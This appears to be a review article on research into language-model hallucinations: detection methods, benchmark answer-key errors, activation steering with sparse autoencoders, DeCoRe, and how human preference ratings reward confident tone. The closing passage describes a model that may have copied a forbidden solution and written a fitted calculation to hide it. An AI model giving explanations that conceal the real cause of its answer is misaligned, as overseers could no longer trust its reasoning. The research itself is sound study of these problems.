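Here *a* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, and *e*, between 0 and 1, is an entailment model's estimate of how well the passage supports the answer. A correct answer scores 0.95 with strong support (*e* = 0.9) and still scores 0.55 with little support (*e* = 0.1), because a passage can help by triggering recall of memorised information.

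A much smaller neural network then learns to predict usefulness from the question and passage alone. Training penalises it unless it scores the more useful of two passages higher by a set margin, and a second term in the loss trains it to predict whether the answer was correct. For a new question, the network scores each of the five retrieved passages, and the highest score serves as the measure of confidence, so if that score is low, the answer is probably wrong.

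Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared this with several existing methods. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same, and treats disagreement as uncertainty. In self-assessment, the model is given its answer alongside the samples and judges whether that answer is true. The table gives results for Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google. Each figure is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

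| Question set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Self-assessment | Passage utility | Passage utility, trained on SQuAD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| WebQuestions | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| PopQA | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| RefuNQ | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

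Passage utility's largest gain was on RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that do not exist. Models tend to answer these confidently and then judge their own answers correct. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, however, passage utility scored lower than self-assessment (0.78 against 0.88).

Sampling can miss an error when a model repeats the same wrong answer. When asked which company the American civil rights organisation NAACP had targeted over unfair practices, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Target Corporation", apparently misled by a passage about the retailer's poor ratings from the NAACP. The correct answer was Lockheed. The repeated samples also named Target, and such agreement counts as confidence under semantic entropy. The passage scores were all very low, which correctly signalled an error.

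Passage utility also takes little computation. It needs five runs of the small network, whereas semantic entropy needs ten extra answers from the language model and up to 45 comparisons between them. A developer can use the scores to decide when a system should decline to answer. Gemma2-27B was right 65% of the time when it answered every question, and 74% of the time when it answered only the 80% with the highest scores.

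The last column of the table is the most relevant to a company whose questions differ from the training data. Accuracy held up on TriviaQA but fell almost to the level of guessing on WebQuestions. The experiments covered only short factual answers, most of which appear in a single Wikipedia passage.

This research was part of a project on customer-service chatbots that the government agency Innovate UK funded from February 2024 to February 2025. A small company led the project and supplied the chatbot platform, while a large company provided banking data and piloted the system. In a talk about the project, *Addressing Hallucinations in Generative AI for Customer Service Applications*, Perez-Beltrachini (2025) used the example of a customer who asks the minimum age for opening a bank account. The bad response is "There is no limit!", while a safe one admits uncertainty and passes the customer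 to a member of staff. The talk included results on the six public question sets but none from the bank pilot, so the reported results do not show how many false answers the method would catch in service. Perez-Beltrachini listed as future work unfamiliar tasks and models, longer answers, and questions that need several steps of reasoning.

### Counting the errors

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compares how often 20 open models hallucinate on 15 tasks. Seven of its eleven authors were at Edinburgh. The leaderboard averages the results into a factuality score, for tasks that depend on world knowledge, and a faithfulness score, for tasks that depend on a supplied text or instruction. One faithfulness task, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a document with another name of the same type, and a faithful model should give the replacement.

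Faithfulness and factuality scores can move in opposite directions. Training Mistral-7B to follow instructions raised faithfulness from 38.6 to 43.3 but lowered factuality from 55.4 to 50.7. Larger models usually improved on both, but more on factuality. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised Llama-2's factuality by 4.4 points and its faithfulness by 1.8. The team attributes this to larger models memorising more and so depending less on the text they are given.

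Small differences in these averages mean little because the averages combine percentages of correct answers with ROUGE scores. The faithfulness score includes ROUGE on XSum, which is a poor measure of faithfulness.

Benchmarks can also have wrong answer keys. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, covers 57 subjects from law to virology. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They named the resulting set MMLU-Redux. Nine of the paper's sixteen authors were at Edinburgh. In virology, 57% of the questions examined were faulty. The answer key was wrong for 33%, and other questions were unclear or had several correct answers. The team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty. The annotators agreed with each other less on virology than on chemistry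 or logic, so the 57% figure is uncertain.

A small calculation shows the effect on a measured error rate. Suppose each question has four options, a share *w* of the keys are wrong, and a model's true error rate is ε. On a question with a wrong key, every correct answer counts as an error. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of them match the key and count as correct. The measured error rate is then

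$$(1-w)\,\varepsilon + w\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right) = w + \left(1 - \frac{4w}{3}\right)\varepsilon$$

In virology, where 33% of the answer keys are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 10% has a measured error rate of 38.6%. Halving the true rate to 5% only lowers the measured rate to 35.8%. Errors in the key matter most for the best models. If the 6.49% of questions that are faulty all had wrong keys, a model with a true error rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 8.3%.

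The ten models tested scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on virology when every question was included, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the sound questions alone. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first. But the new ranking is not reliable either, because only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, and a single question separates a score of 0.93 from one of 0.91.

In law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the questions with their faulty answer keys, which would let them gain marks by repeating errors from their training data.

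### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Many detectors use a small classifier, called a probe, to look for signs of error in the model's activations. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), all at Samsung's AI laboratory in Warsaw, examined a leading method, ReDeEP. It scored 0.73 on the RAGTruth dataset, on the same scale as the table above. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data. The model hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the structured-data task, against 52% and 46% for the other two. The team built a detector that simply flagged every response to the structured-data task, and it scored 0.71.

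They then trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. A linear probe's score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and every other method scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The probes had apparently learned to recognise features of the dataset, such as the type of task, instead of hallucination. Passage utility uses text rather than activations and kept more of its accuracy on new question sets, but it showed the same weakness on WebQuestions.

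Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on the activations of six small open models and transferred them between English and Arabic and between datasets. For most models some of the signal carried over, but changing the language always reduced accuracy. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) achieved 0.95 with a simple probe, but only on controlled pairs of examples. They limit their claims to that setting, and the score is little evidence of how well a detector would work on a bank's chatbot.

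Probes normally need access to the model's activations, which companies do not release for their strongest models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead has a second, open model read the answer and probes that model's activations. Its tests included two closed models. Each probe works with only one reading model, so switching to another requires training a new probe.

There is also some doubt about which errors detectors catch. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) retested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two language models, and separated confident errors from responses such as "I'm not sure". The detectors flagged the openly uncertain responses more often than the confident errors. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata counted refusals as wrong answers, so their scores may partly reflect refusals, which a user can recognise without a detector.

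Kim and colleagues further divided the confident errors by whether rephrasing the question removed them. Some disappeared, which showed that the model could produce the right answer. Those that persisted through every rephrasing were the hardest to detect and correct. Activations were more informative about these errors than the wording of the answer or the variation between samples, so probes may still be useful even though they have performed poorly on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend using probes for narrower tasks, such as recognising whether a model has information about a particular person or detecting a knowledge conflict.

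## Steering a model between its memory and a document

Probes may still be useful for narrower jobs, such as detecting when a document contradicts a model's memory, which is called a knowledge conflict. Developers would also like to control which of the two the model uses. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) attempted both in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. Their method, SpARE, changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Five of the nine authors were at Edinburgh, including Pasquale Minervini and the first author, Yu Zhao (who is not the Zheng Zhao who developed HERMAN).

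Steering a model toward either its memory or a document is useful. A chatbot that answers questions about a company's staff rules should follow the document that contains them, but a model that reads a web page with planted misinformation should rely on what it learned in training.

### Finding the conflict

A language model processes text through a stack of layers; Llama3-8B has 32. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state (4,096 numbers in Llama3-8B), and each layer adds to their values. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt matters most here because the model uses it to compute the first token of its answer.

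A linear probe is about the simplest classifier one can apply to such a list. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(y=1 \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}}}$$

Here **x** is the activation, **w** is the list of weights and *y* = 1 means there is a conflict. Such a classifier can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already computed the information and stored it in a simple form.

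In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes for each layer of Llama3-8B to detect whether a passage contradicted the model's memory. Half of the examples paired a question with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, and half with one that contradicted it. In the earliest layers the probes were no better than guessing. They began to improve at around layer 8, reached about 90% accuracy at layers 13 and 14, and then got slightly worse. Probes also worked best in the middle layers of Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B.

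A plausible explanation for the peak in the middle layers is that the model cannot represent a conflict between two answers until it has retrieved one from the passage and the other from memory, which takes several layers. The last layers turn the hidden state into a prediction of the next token, and the existence of a conflict matters less for that. The evidence fits this account but does not prove it. After layer 14, the probes did much worse on what each layer added than on the running total, which suggests that later layers add no further information about the conflict.

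Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to predict which source the model was about to use. The accuracy of these probes rose until layer 16, two layers after the conflict probes peaked, so the model may detect the conflict before it selects a source. But the gap is small, and where probe accuracy peaks is only indirect evidence of the order of the two computations.

When the model went on to follow the passage, its hidden states between layers 20 and 30 were also more skewed, with a few very large values and many small ones. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) found that activations are more concentrated in a few values when a passage contradicts the model's memory. That paper links the concentration to unfamiliar or difficult input in general, so the pattern may not be specific to the choice between memory and a passage.

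The probes might also be detecting odd-sounding text rather than a clash with memory. The contradictory passages came from NQ-Swap, and a passage with a swapped name can read oddly even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. Running the probes on altered passages about questions the model cannot answer from memory could test this.

### Sparse autoencoders

A developer who knows that a model's memory conflicts with a document still needs a way to change which one the model uses. Earlier methods edited the model's hidden state directly, but each number in that state helps represent many concepts, so an edit meant to change the choice of source can disturb unrelated concepts.

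A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of features. It has far more features than the hidden state has numbers, but only a few are active at once. One half of the network, the encoder, computes the features, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(W(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{b}'\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

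In these equations **h** is the hidden state, and *W*, **b** and **b′** are learned numbers. The function σ prevents any feature from being negative. The value *z*ᵢ gives the strength of feature *i*, and **f**ᵢ is the feature's direction, meaning the pattern it contributes to the hidden state. Training typically minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_0$$

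where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and γ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the *k* largest features.

Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, but this formula doesn't guarantee it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a collection of linear probes without known labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature detects.

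The autoencoders in the SpARE experiments had 131,072 features per layer, 32 times the size of the Llama models' hidden states. Zhao and colleagues used autoencoders published by other groups for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, but trained their own for Llama2-7B, which took about 300 hours per layer on a high-end graphics processor. They describe SpARE as "training-free", which is accurate only if a suitable autoencoder already exists.

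### Choosing features and editing them

SpARE begins with a set of questions whose passages contradict the model's memory. The team ran the model on them and sorted the cases by whether its answer followed the passage or its memory. They then recorded the features at the last token of each prompt and looked for those that differed between the two groups.

To rank the features they used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

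$$I(Z_i;Y)=\sum_{z,\,y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

*Z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and *Y* is the source of the answer. If a feature is active equally often in both groups, its strength doesn't help predict the source, so the fraction equals 1 everywhere and the mutual information is zero. A feature that is active whenever the model followed the passage, and never when it followed memory, would have the highest possible mutual information. SpARE keeps the top features in each layer until they account for a fixed share of the total, 7% for Llama3-8B and 1% for Gemma2-9B. In Gemma, it kept several dozen features per layer. About 128 examples were enough, and adding more helped only slightly.

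Mutual information doesn't show which behaviour a feature is linked to, so the team compared averages. A feature that was stronger on average when the model followed the passage became a context feature, and the others became memory features. The target *z*_C is a context feature's average strength when the model followed the passage, and *z*_M is a memory feature's average strength when the model followed memory. Each target is zero for features outside its group.

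Suppose the developer wants the model to rely on memory. For each feature, SpARE computes an amount to remove and an amount to add:

$$z^-=\min(z,\,z_C), \qquad z^+=\max(z_M-z,\,0)$$

A context feature with a strength of 3 and a target of 2 loses 2. If its strength were only 1.2, it would lose 1.2, all it had. A memory feature with a strength of 0.5 and a target of 1.5 gains 1. If its strength were already 2, it would gain nothing because it would be above its target.

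The decoder *g* turns these amounts back into changes to the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\big(-g(\mathbf{z}^-)+g(\mathbf{z}^+)\big)$$

The number α sets the strength of the edit. With α at 1, the edit in the example subtracts 2 units of the context feature's direction and adds 1 unit of the memory feature's. For Llama3-8B the team set α to 2, which doubles both changes. The edit then subtracts 4 units of a feature whose strength was only 3, so the limits in the previous step are guaranteed only when α is at most 1. Swapping *z*_C and *z*_M steers the model towards the passage instead.

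When the team changed the features and rebuilt the whole hidden state from them, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out information that the model needs. Adding only the change to the original hidden state avoids this problem, but a good deal of what the model computes still lies outside the features that researchers can inspect.

SpARE makes its edits only at the last token of the prompt. In the main experiments the team edited four neighbouring layers in the middle of each Llama model and six later ones in Gemma2-9B. When they edited one layer at a time, the most effective layers were those where the probes had detected conflicts best.

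### How well SpARE worked

The team tested SpARE on two sets of questions, NQSwap and Macnoise, in which the passage gives a different answer from the one the model remembers. Each prompt also contained three worked examples in which the passage and the model's memory agreed, so the examples gave no hint about which to prefer. An answer counted only if it matched the desired one exactly.

The table shows the percentage of matching answers for Llama3-8B. Activation addition adds the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference. "Examples in the prompt" means changing the worked examples so they demonstrate the desired choice. Spectral editing, another Edinburgh method, is covered below.

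| Method | NQSwap, towards memory | NQSwap, towards passage | Macnoise, towards memory | Macnoise, towards passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
| Activation addition | 37.9 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.0 |
| Spectral editing, linear | 21.0 | 43.6 | 12.8 | 69.8 |
| Spectral editing, non-linear | 13.6 | 57.1 | 14.2 | 72.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
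| Examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |

The other two models gave similar results on NQSwap. Steering towards memory raised Llama2-7B's score from 22.2% to 43.8% and Gemma2-9B's from 26.3% to 44.1%. Steering towards the passage raised Llama2-7B's score from 41.7% to 69.3% and Gemma2-9B's from 46.0% to 73.8%.

Zhao and colleagues report that SpARE outperformed other methods that edit activations by 10%, methods that contrast two sets of predictions by 15%, and examples in the prompt by 7%. Its lead over examples was sometimes much smaller. When steering Gemma2-9B towards memory on NQSwap, SpARE scored 44.1% and the examples 43.1%, and the examples' score varied by more than three points between runs. A developer who can write a good prompt gains little from SpARE on that task. On Macnoise, though, examples meant to promote the passage made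 Llama3-8B use it less.

Every method was worse at steering a model towards its memory than towards the passage. Even with SpARE, Llama3-8B gave the remembered answer less than half the time, which would make the method a poor defence against misinformation.

The team also removed parts of SpARE to see which ones mattered. Making the same edit regardless of each feature's current strength gave results close to those without steering. Adding the desired features without removing the others gave worse results than no steering. When the team only removed features, accuracy fell to zero for answers from both memory and the document. SpARE therefore depends on balancing the two changes fairly carefully.

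All three models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the answers were a few words long. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for long answers or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The developer must also know in advance which source to trust, because SpARE does not choose between the two.

### Later tests of steering with features

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), an outside group, repeated part of this work in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They tested SpARE on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using only questions on which the model had ignored the passage, a harder test. On NQ-Swap, SpARE changed 49% to 70% of these answers to the passage's, compared with 14% to 23% for a prompting method and 8% to 15% for context-aware decoding. This confirms SpARE's main claim,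 at least for steering towards a passage.

They also found that many of SpARE's features do nothing useful. In layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, strengthening certain single features worked better than editing the whole set. The best feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low by mutual information, so a developer relying on the ranking would have to include many weak features to reach it.

Their alternative chooses features by how they affect each other. They strengthened each candidate in turn and recorded which others became more active. If many features activate the same one, they probably act through it, so the method keeps it. In Gemma-2-9B it needed only eight features across all layers. Across the three models and two datasets, it changed 18% more answers than SpARE. More than half of that gain came from Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise, where SpARE had apparently edited the wrong layers.

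The group's most important result is about the side effects of steering. They steered the models towards the passage on questions where the passage and memory already agreed, so steering should have changed nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on NQ-Swap, with the new method labelled "key paths".

| Model | Ignored passages, SpARE | Ignored passages, key paths | No conflict, no steering | No conflict, SpARE | No conflict, key paths |
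|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 99.0 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 100.0 | 76.8 | 99.2 |

If a developer steered Gemma-2-9B on every question in a collection containing only these two kinds, SpARE would correct about 69 answers for every hundred ignored passages and spoil about 23 for every hundred questions without a conflict. It would therefore spoil more answers than it corrected unless the model would otherwise have ignored the passage in at least a quarter of the questions. For the key-path method, the break-even point is about 1%. A developer could also run a conflict probe first and steer only when it detects a conflict, as Zhao and colleagues had suggested, but with a probe that is right 90% of the time, steering would still spoil some answers.

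Other work raises doubts about selecting features by correlation at all. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients researchers use to find features with the effect of steering those features. The typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and between 21% and 50% of the coefficients had the wrong sign. SpARE uses mutual-information scores instead, but both kinds of score measure association. A feature can be associated with a choice because it helps cause that choice or because something else causes both.

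*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether copying five features from one prompt into another would change which verb a model preferred. The edit never worked with features from a standard autoencoder, on either GPT-2 or Pythia-160M. With features from two corrected versions of the autoencoder, it worked on 7% and 9% of the GPT-2 examples. Both models are small and old, and SpARE edits far more than five features, so this is weak evidence against SpARE. It does suggest that the features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training.

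Researchers disagree about whether autoencoders are worth the trouble. AxBench, a 2025 comparison, concluded that even simple methods steer models better than autoencoders do, while *Steering LLMs?* argues the opposite. Model size is also a practical obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable autoencoders for models with 70 billion or more parameters and considered training their own too expensive.

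Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, use a simple method that doesn't need an autoencoder. They had a language model write pairs of sentences containing the same wrong answer to a question. For the question of which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica), one sentence said it was in the Americas, while the other mentioned the Americas only as a source of seeds for gardeners. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence to get a single vector. Adding this vector makes a model rely on memory, and subtracting it makes the model copy from the text.

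The researchers concluded that copying is easier to induce than memory is to restore. Inducing copying took a tenth of the strength and worked at several places in the prompt, whereas restoring memory worked only at the wrong answer itself and made the output less fluent. However, on one question set, the best edit to Gemma2-2B restored the remembered answer more often (66% of cases) than it induced copying (34%). The two tests used different kinds of misleading text, so these figures are not directly comparable. The effects were much weaker in the smallest model, which has one billion parameters.

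### Spectral editing

Two other Edinburgh methods also intervene while the model is running. Yifu Qiu, Shay Cohen and others introduced the first in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). It looks for directions in the hidden state that vary together with good or bad examples, rather than for individual features.

The method needs three sets of activations, from neutral, truthful and untruthful text. It first calculates the covariance between the neutral and the truthful activations, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra, then breaks the result into separate directions and orders them by strength. If the columns of a matrix *U* hold the strongest directions, the edit

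$$\mathbf{h}_{+} = U U^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

keeps the part of the hidden state that lies along them and discards the rest. For the untruthful examples the method does the reverse, discarding the strongest directions and keeping the others. It then combines the two edited versions. Suppose a hidden state has a component of 3 along a direction linked to truthful text and a component of 2 along one linked to false text. Roughly speaking, the edit keeps the 3 and removes the 2.

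A projection of this kind can only capture linear patterns. A second version first transforms the activations with a non-linear function and edits the result, so it can capture more complicated patterns.

Qiu and colleagues designed spectral editing to make models more truthful and less biased, and tested it for those purposes on six open models. It did less well on knowledge conflicts, as the table of SpARE's results shows. The non-linear version increased Llama3-8B's use of the NQSwap passages from 42.7% to 57.1%, but when the aim was to promote memory, both versions made Llama3-8B use memory less than without steering. On Macnoise, however, the linear version raised Gemma2-9B's use of memory from 17.1% to 28.1%. The SpARE team ran these comparisons on a task that spectral editing was not designed for, so they are weak evidence of how well it makes a model truthful.

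### DeCoRe and retrieval heads

The second method changes the model's predictions without altering the main model's hidden state. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Each layer has many heads, and other researchers had found that a small number, which they called retrieval heads, do much of the copying from long texts. To identify these heads, researchers hide a fact in a long document, ask the model about it, and count how often each head copies the right words.

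DeCoRe runs the model twice. The first run is normal, and in the second the software switches off the top retrieval heads, so that the model has trouble reading the document and is more likely to make something up. DeCoRe then favours tokens that the normal model considers more probable than the impaired one does:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x)\big]$$

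Suppose the passage supports the answer "Jones" but the model's memory favors "Smith". The normal model gives Jones a probability of 0.45 and Smith 0.50, so it would answer Smith. With its retrieval heads turned off, it gives Jones 0.10 and Smith 0.80. When α is 1, the formula squares the normal model's probability and divides it by the probability with the heads off. Jones scores 0.45² / 0.10, or about 2.0, and Smith scores 0.50² / 0.80, or about 0.3, so the answer changes to Jones.

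The method sets α for each token using the entropy of the normal model's prediction. Entropy is close to zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token, and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. The correction is therefore strongest when the model is least certain, and does little about answers that are confident but wrong.

Three of the paper's eight authors were at Edinburgh. Aryo Gema led the work during an internship at the drug company AstraZeneca. The table compares the unmodified model, context-aware decoding and DeCoRe on two sizes of Llama3. All figures are percentages, except those for XSum, which come from an automatic measure of factual consistency.

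| Test | 8B, unmodified | 8B, context-aware | 8B, DeCoRe | 70B, unmodified | 70B, context-aware | 70B, DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries | 47.6 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 74.2 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Questions with a sound document | 69.7 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| MemoTrap (resisting memorised text) | 65.9 | – | 74.1 | 68.5 | – | 74.1 |
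| Following written instructions | 70.2 | – | 68.4 | 77.5 | – | 78.6 |
| TriviaQA, no document | 56.6 | – | 56.4 | 74.8 | – | 74.8 |

DeCoRe improved the summaries and the answers to NQ-Swap, but context-aware decoding improved both more. Unlike context-aware decoding, DeCoRe also works when there is no separate document to remove. On MemoTrap, which tests whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against a memorised phrase, DeCoRe did better than every other method tested. It made almost no difference on questions that depended on memory alone, as expected if retrieval heads mainly read from the prompt.

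DeCoRe had mixed results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It raised the share of the 8B model's answers that were both true and informative from 44.6% to 53.0%, but lowered the 70B model's share from 66.5% to 49.1%. The 70B model's answers became slightly more truthful but much less informative, and it declined to comment more often.

DeCoRe is easier to adopt than SpARE because it needs neither an autoencoder nor a collection of conflicting questions, and it has been shown to work at 70 billion parameters. However, it computes every token twice, and it was built to strengthen the use of a document, whereas SpARE can steer a model toward either the document or its memory. Their NQ-Swap scores are not comparable, because the DeCoRe team used versions of Llama3 trained to follow instructions and accepted any response that contained the right answer.

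### Conflicts and hallucinations

If knowledge conflicts caused most hallucinations, a probe trained to detect conflicts should also detect hallucinations. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025) tested this at the University of Bari in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They first repeated the Edinburgh experiment on Llama-3-8B and detected conflicts with about 80% accuracy, compared with 90% in the original. The signal again peaked in the middle layers.

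They then gave the same model questions with answers that other models had written, some of them hallucinated, and applied the conflict probes to its activations. The probes scored close to 0.5, the level of guessing, at distinguishing hallucinated answers from the others, and their accuracy declined in the layers where they had detected conflicts best. In the reverse test, probes trained to detect hallucinations in another model, Falcon-7B, scored 0.66 on that task when they used the model's output scores, but only 0.52 on knowledge conflicts.

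Laraspata and colleagues conclude that conflicts do not fully account for hallucinations. That is very likely true, since a model can invent an answer about something absent from its training data, with no document in the prompt to contradict it. But their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Probes often fail on unfamiliar data even when the task stays the same, and here the prompt format changed along with the task. The model was also given other models' hallucinations instead of producing its own, and each direction of the test used only one model.

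Their study concerned factual errors, whereas SpARE and DeCoRe mainly address unfaithfulness to a document, and fixing one problem can cause the other. The NQ-Swap passages are false, so when SpARE makes Llama3-8B follow 78% of them instead of 43%, the model becomes more faithful to the text but gives more false answers. A model that scores high on this test therefore suits a company whose documents are correct, but it is more likely to repeat errors found in search results.

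A more useful system would identify which source was more likely to be right. *SPARK* (2026) trains a model to adjust how much it relies on memory, and tests it both when memory is right and the passage wrong and vice versa. On two small Qwen3 models, its average results matched or beat those of the best competing method in both situations. From layer 15 of the smaller model onwards, training also made the activations for the two situations easier to tell apart. Developers no longer have to choose a source in advance, but they do have to change the model through training, which SpARE was designed to avoid.

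## What preference training rewards in answers and explanations

Training can change which source a model relies on, but it can also teach the model unintended habits. In preference training, the reward model learns from people's choices, so if those people overlook false statements, the reward model will probably fail to penalize such statements.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how far this happens. Tom Hosking was at Edinburgh, Phil Blunsom at the AI company Cohere, and Max Bartolo at Cohere and University College London.

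### Raters and confident answers

The team collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and sets of how-to instructions, written by four language models and by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. A different group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The team told this group to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

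The team then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the overall score:

$$\hat{s} = b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

Here *ŝ* is the predicted score, *b* is the score of a text without errors, *e*ₖ is 1 if the text contains error *k* and 0 if not, and *w*ₖ is the number of points deducted for error *k*. The method, lasso regression, penalises large weights, so an error that hardly helps to predict the score gets a weight of zero.

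Refusing to answer lowered the score the most. False statements and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no weight, but each occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the experiment can't show whether raters would have minded them.

A low weight could mean that raters don't care about false statements or don't notice them. The team found evidence that raters often don't notice. The team generated 1,500 new texts, some with a hidden instruction telling the model to sound either cautious or authoritative, and then checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of texts with a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%.

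| Tone | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked 300 texts across five conditions, or about 60 for each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing. But neither problem is likely to explain why crowdworkers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative texts but at more than half that rate in cautious ones.

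Asking raters to check for errors separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because their general impression of a response affects the check. The team included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant didn't make these responses less true, but the crowdworkers marked them as containing more factual errors.

Texts that seemed more assertive tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises scores, since better answers may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

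The models in this study are obsolete, but its main finding is about people. The study also suggests a partial remedy, since crowdworkers who had looked for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely.

### Rewarding an explanation that hides the cause

A rater with enough time can check a fact, but can't tell from an explanation's text whether it gives the real cause of an answer. This matters because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied how a reward model affects this reasoning.

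The project was part of the Mercury Machine Learning Lab, a collaboration between the University of Amsterdam, Delft University of Technology and the travel company Booking.com. Pedro Ferreira and Wilker Aziz were at Amsterdam. Titov is a professor at both Amsterdam and Edinburgh, where he holds a personal chair in natural language processing, according to his Edinburgh staff page, *Ivan Titov* (2024). The paper is therefore connected to Edinburgh through his second affiliation.

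In one of the two experiments, the prompt contains a "math book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them. The model has to answer one of the solved problems but is told not to use the solutions. One problem, for example, is to find when two trains that depart every 16 and 17 minutes will next meet. A model multiplied 16 by 17 and answered 272 minutes, without mentioning the book. The calculation is correct, but the model could have copied the answer and written a calculation to fit.

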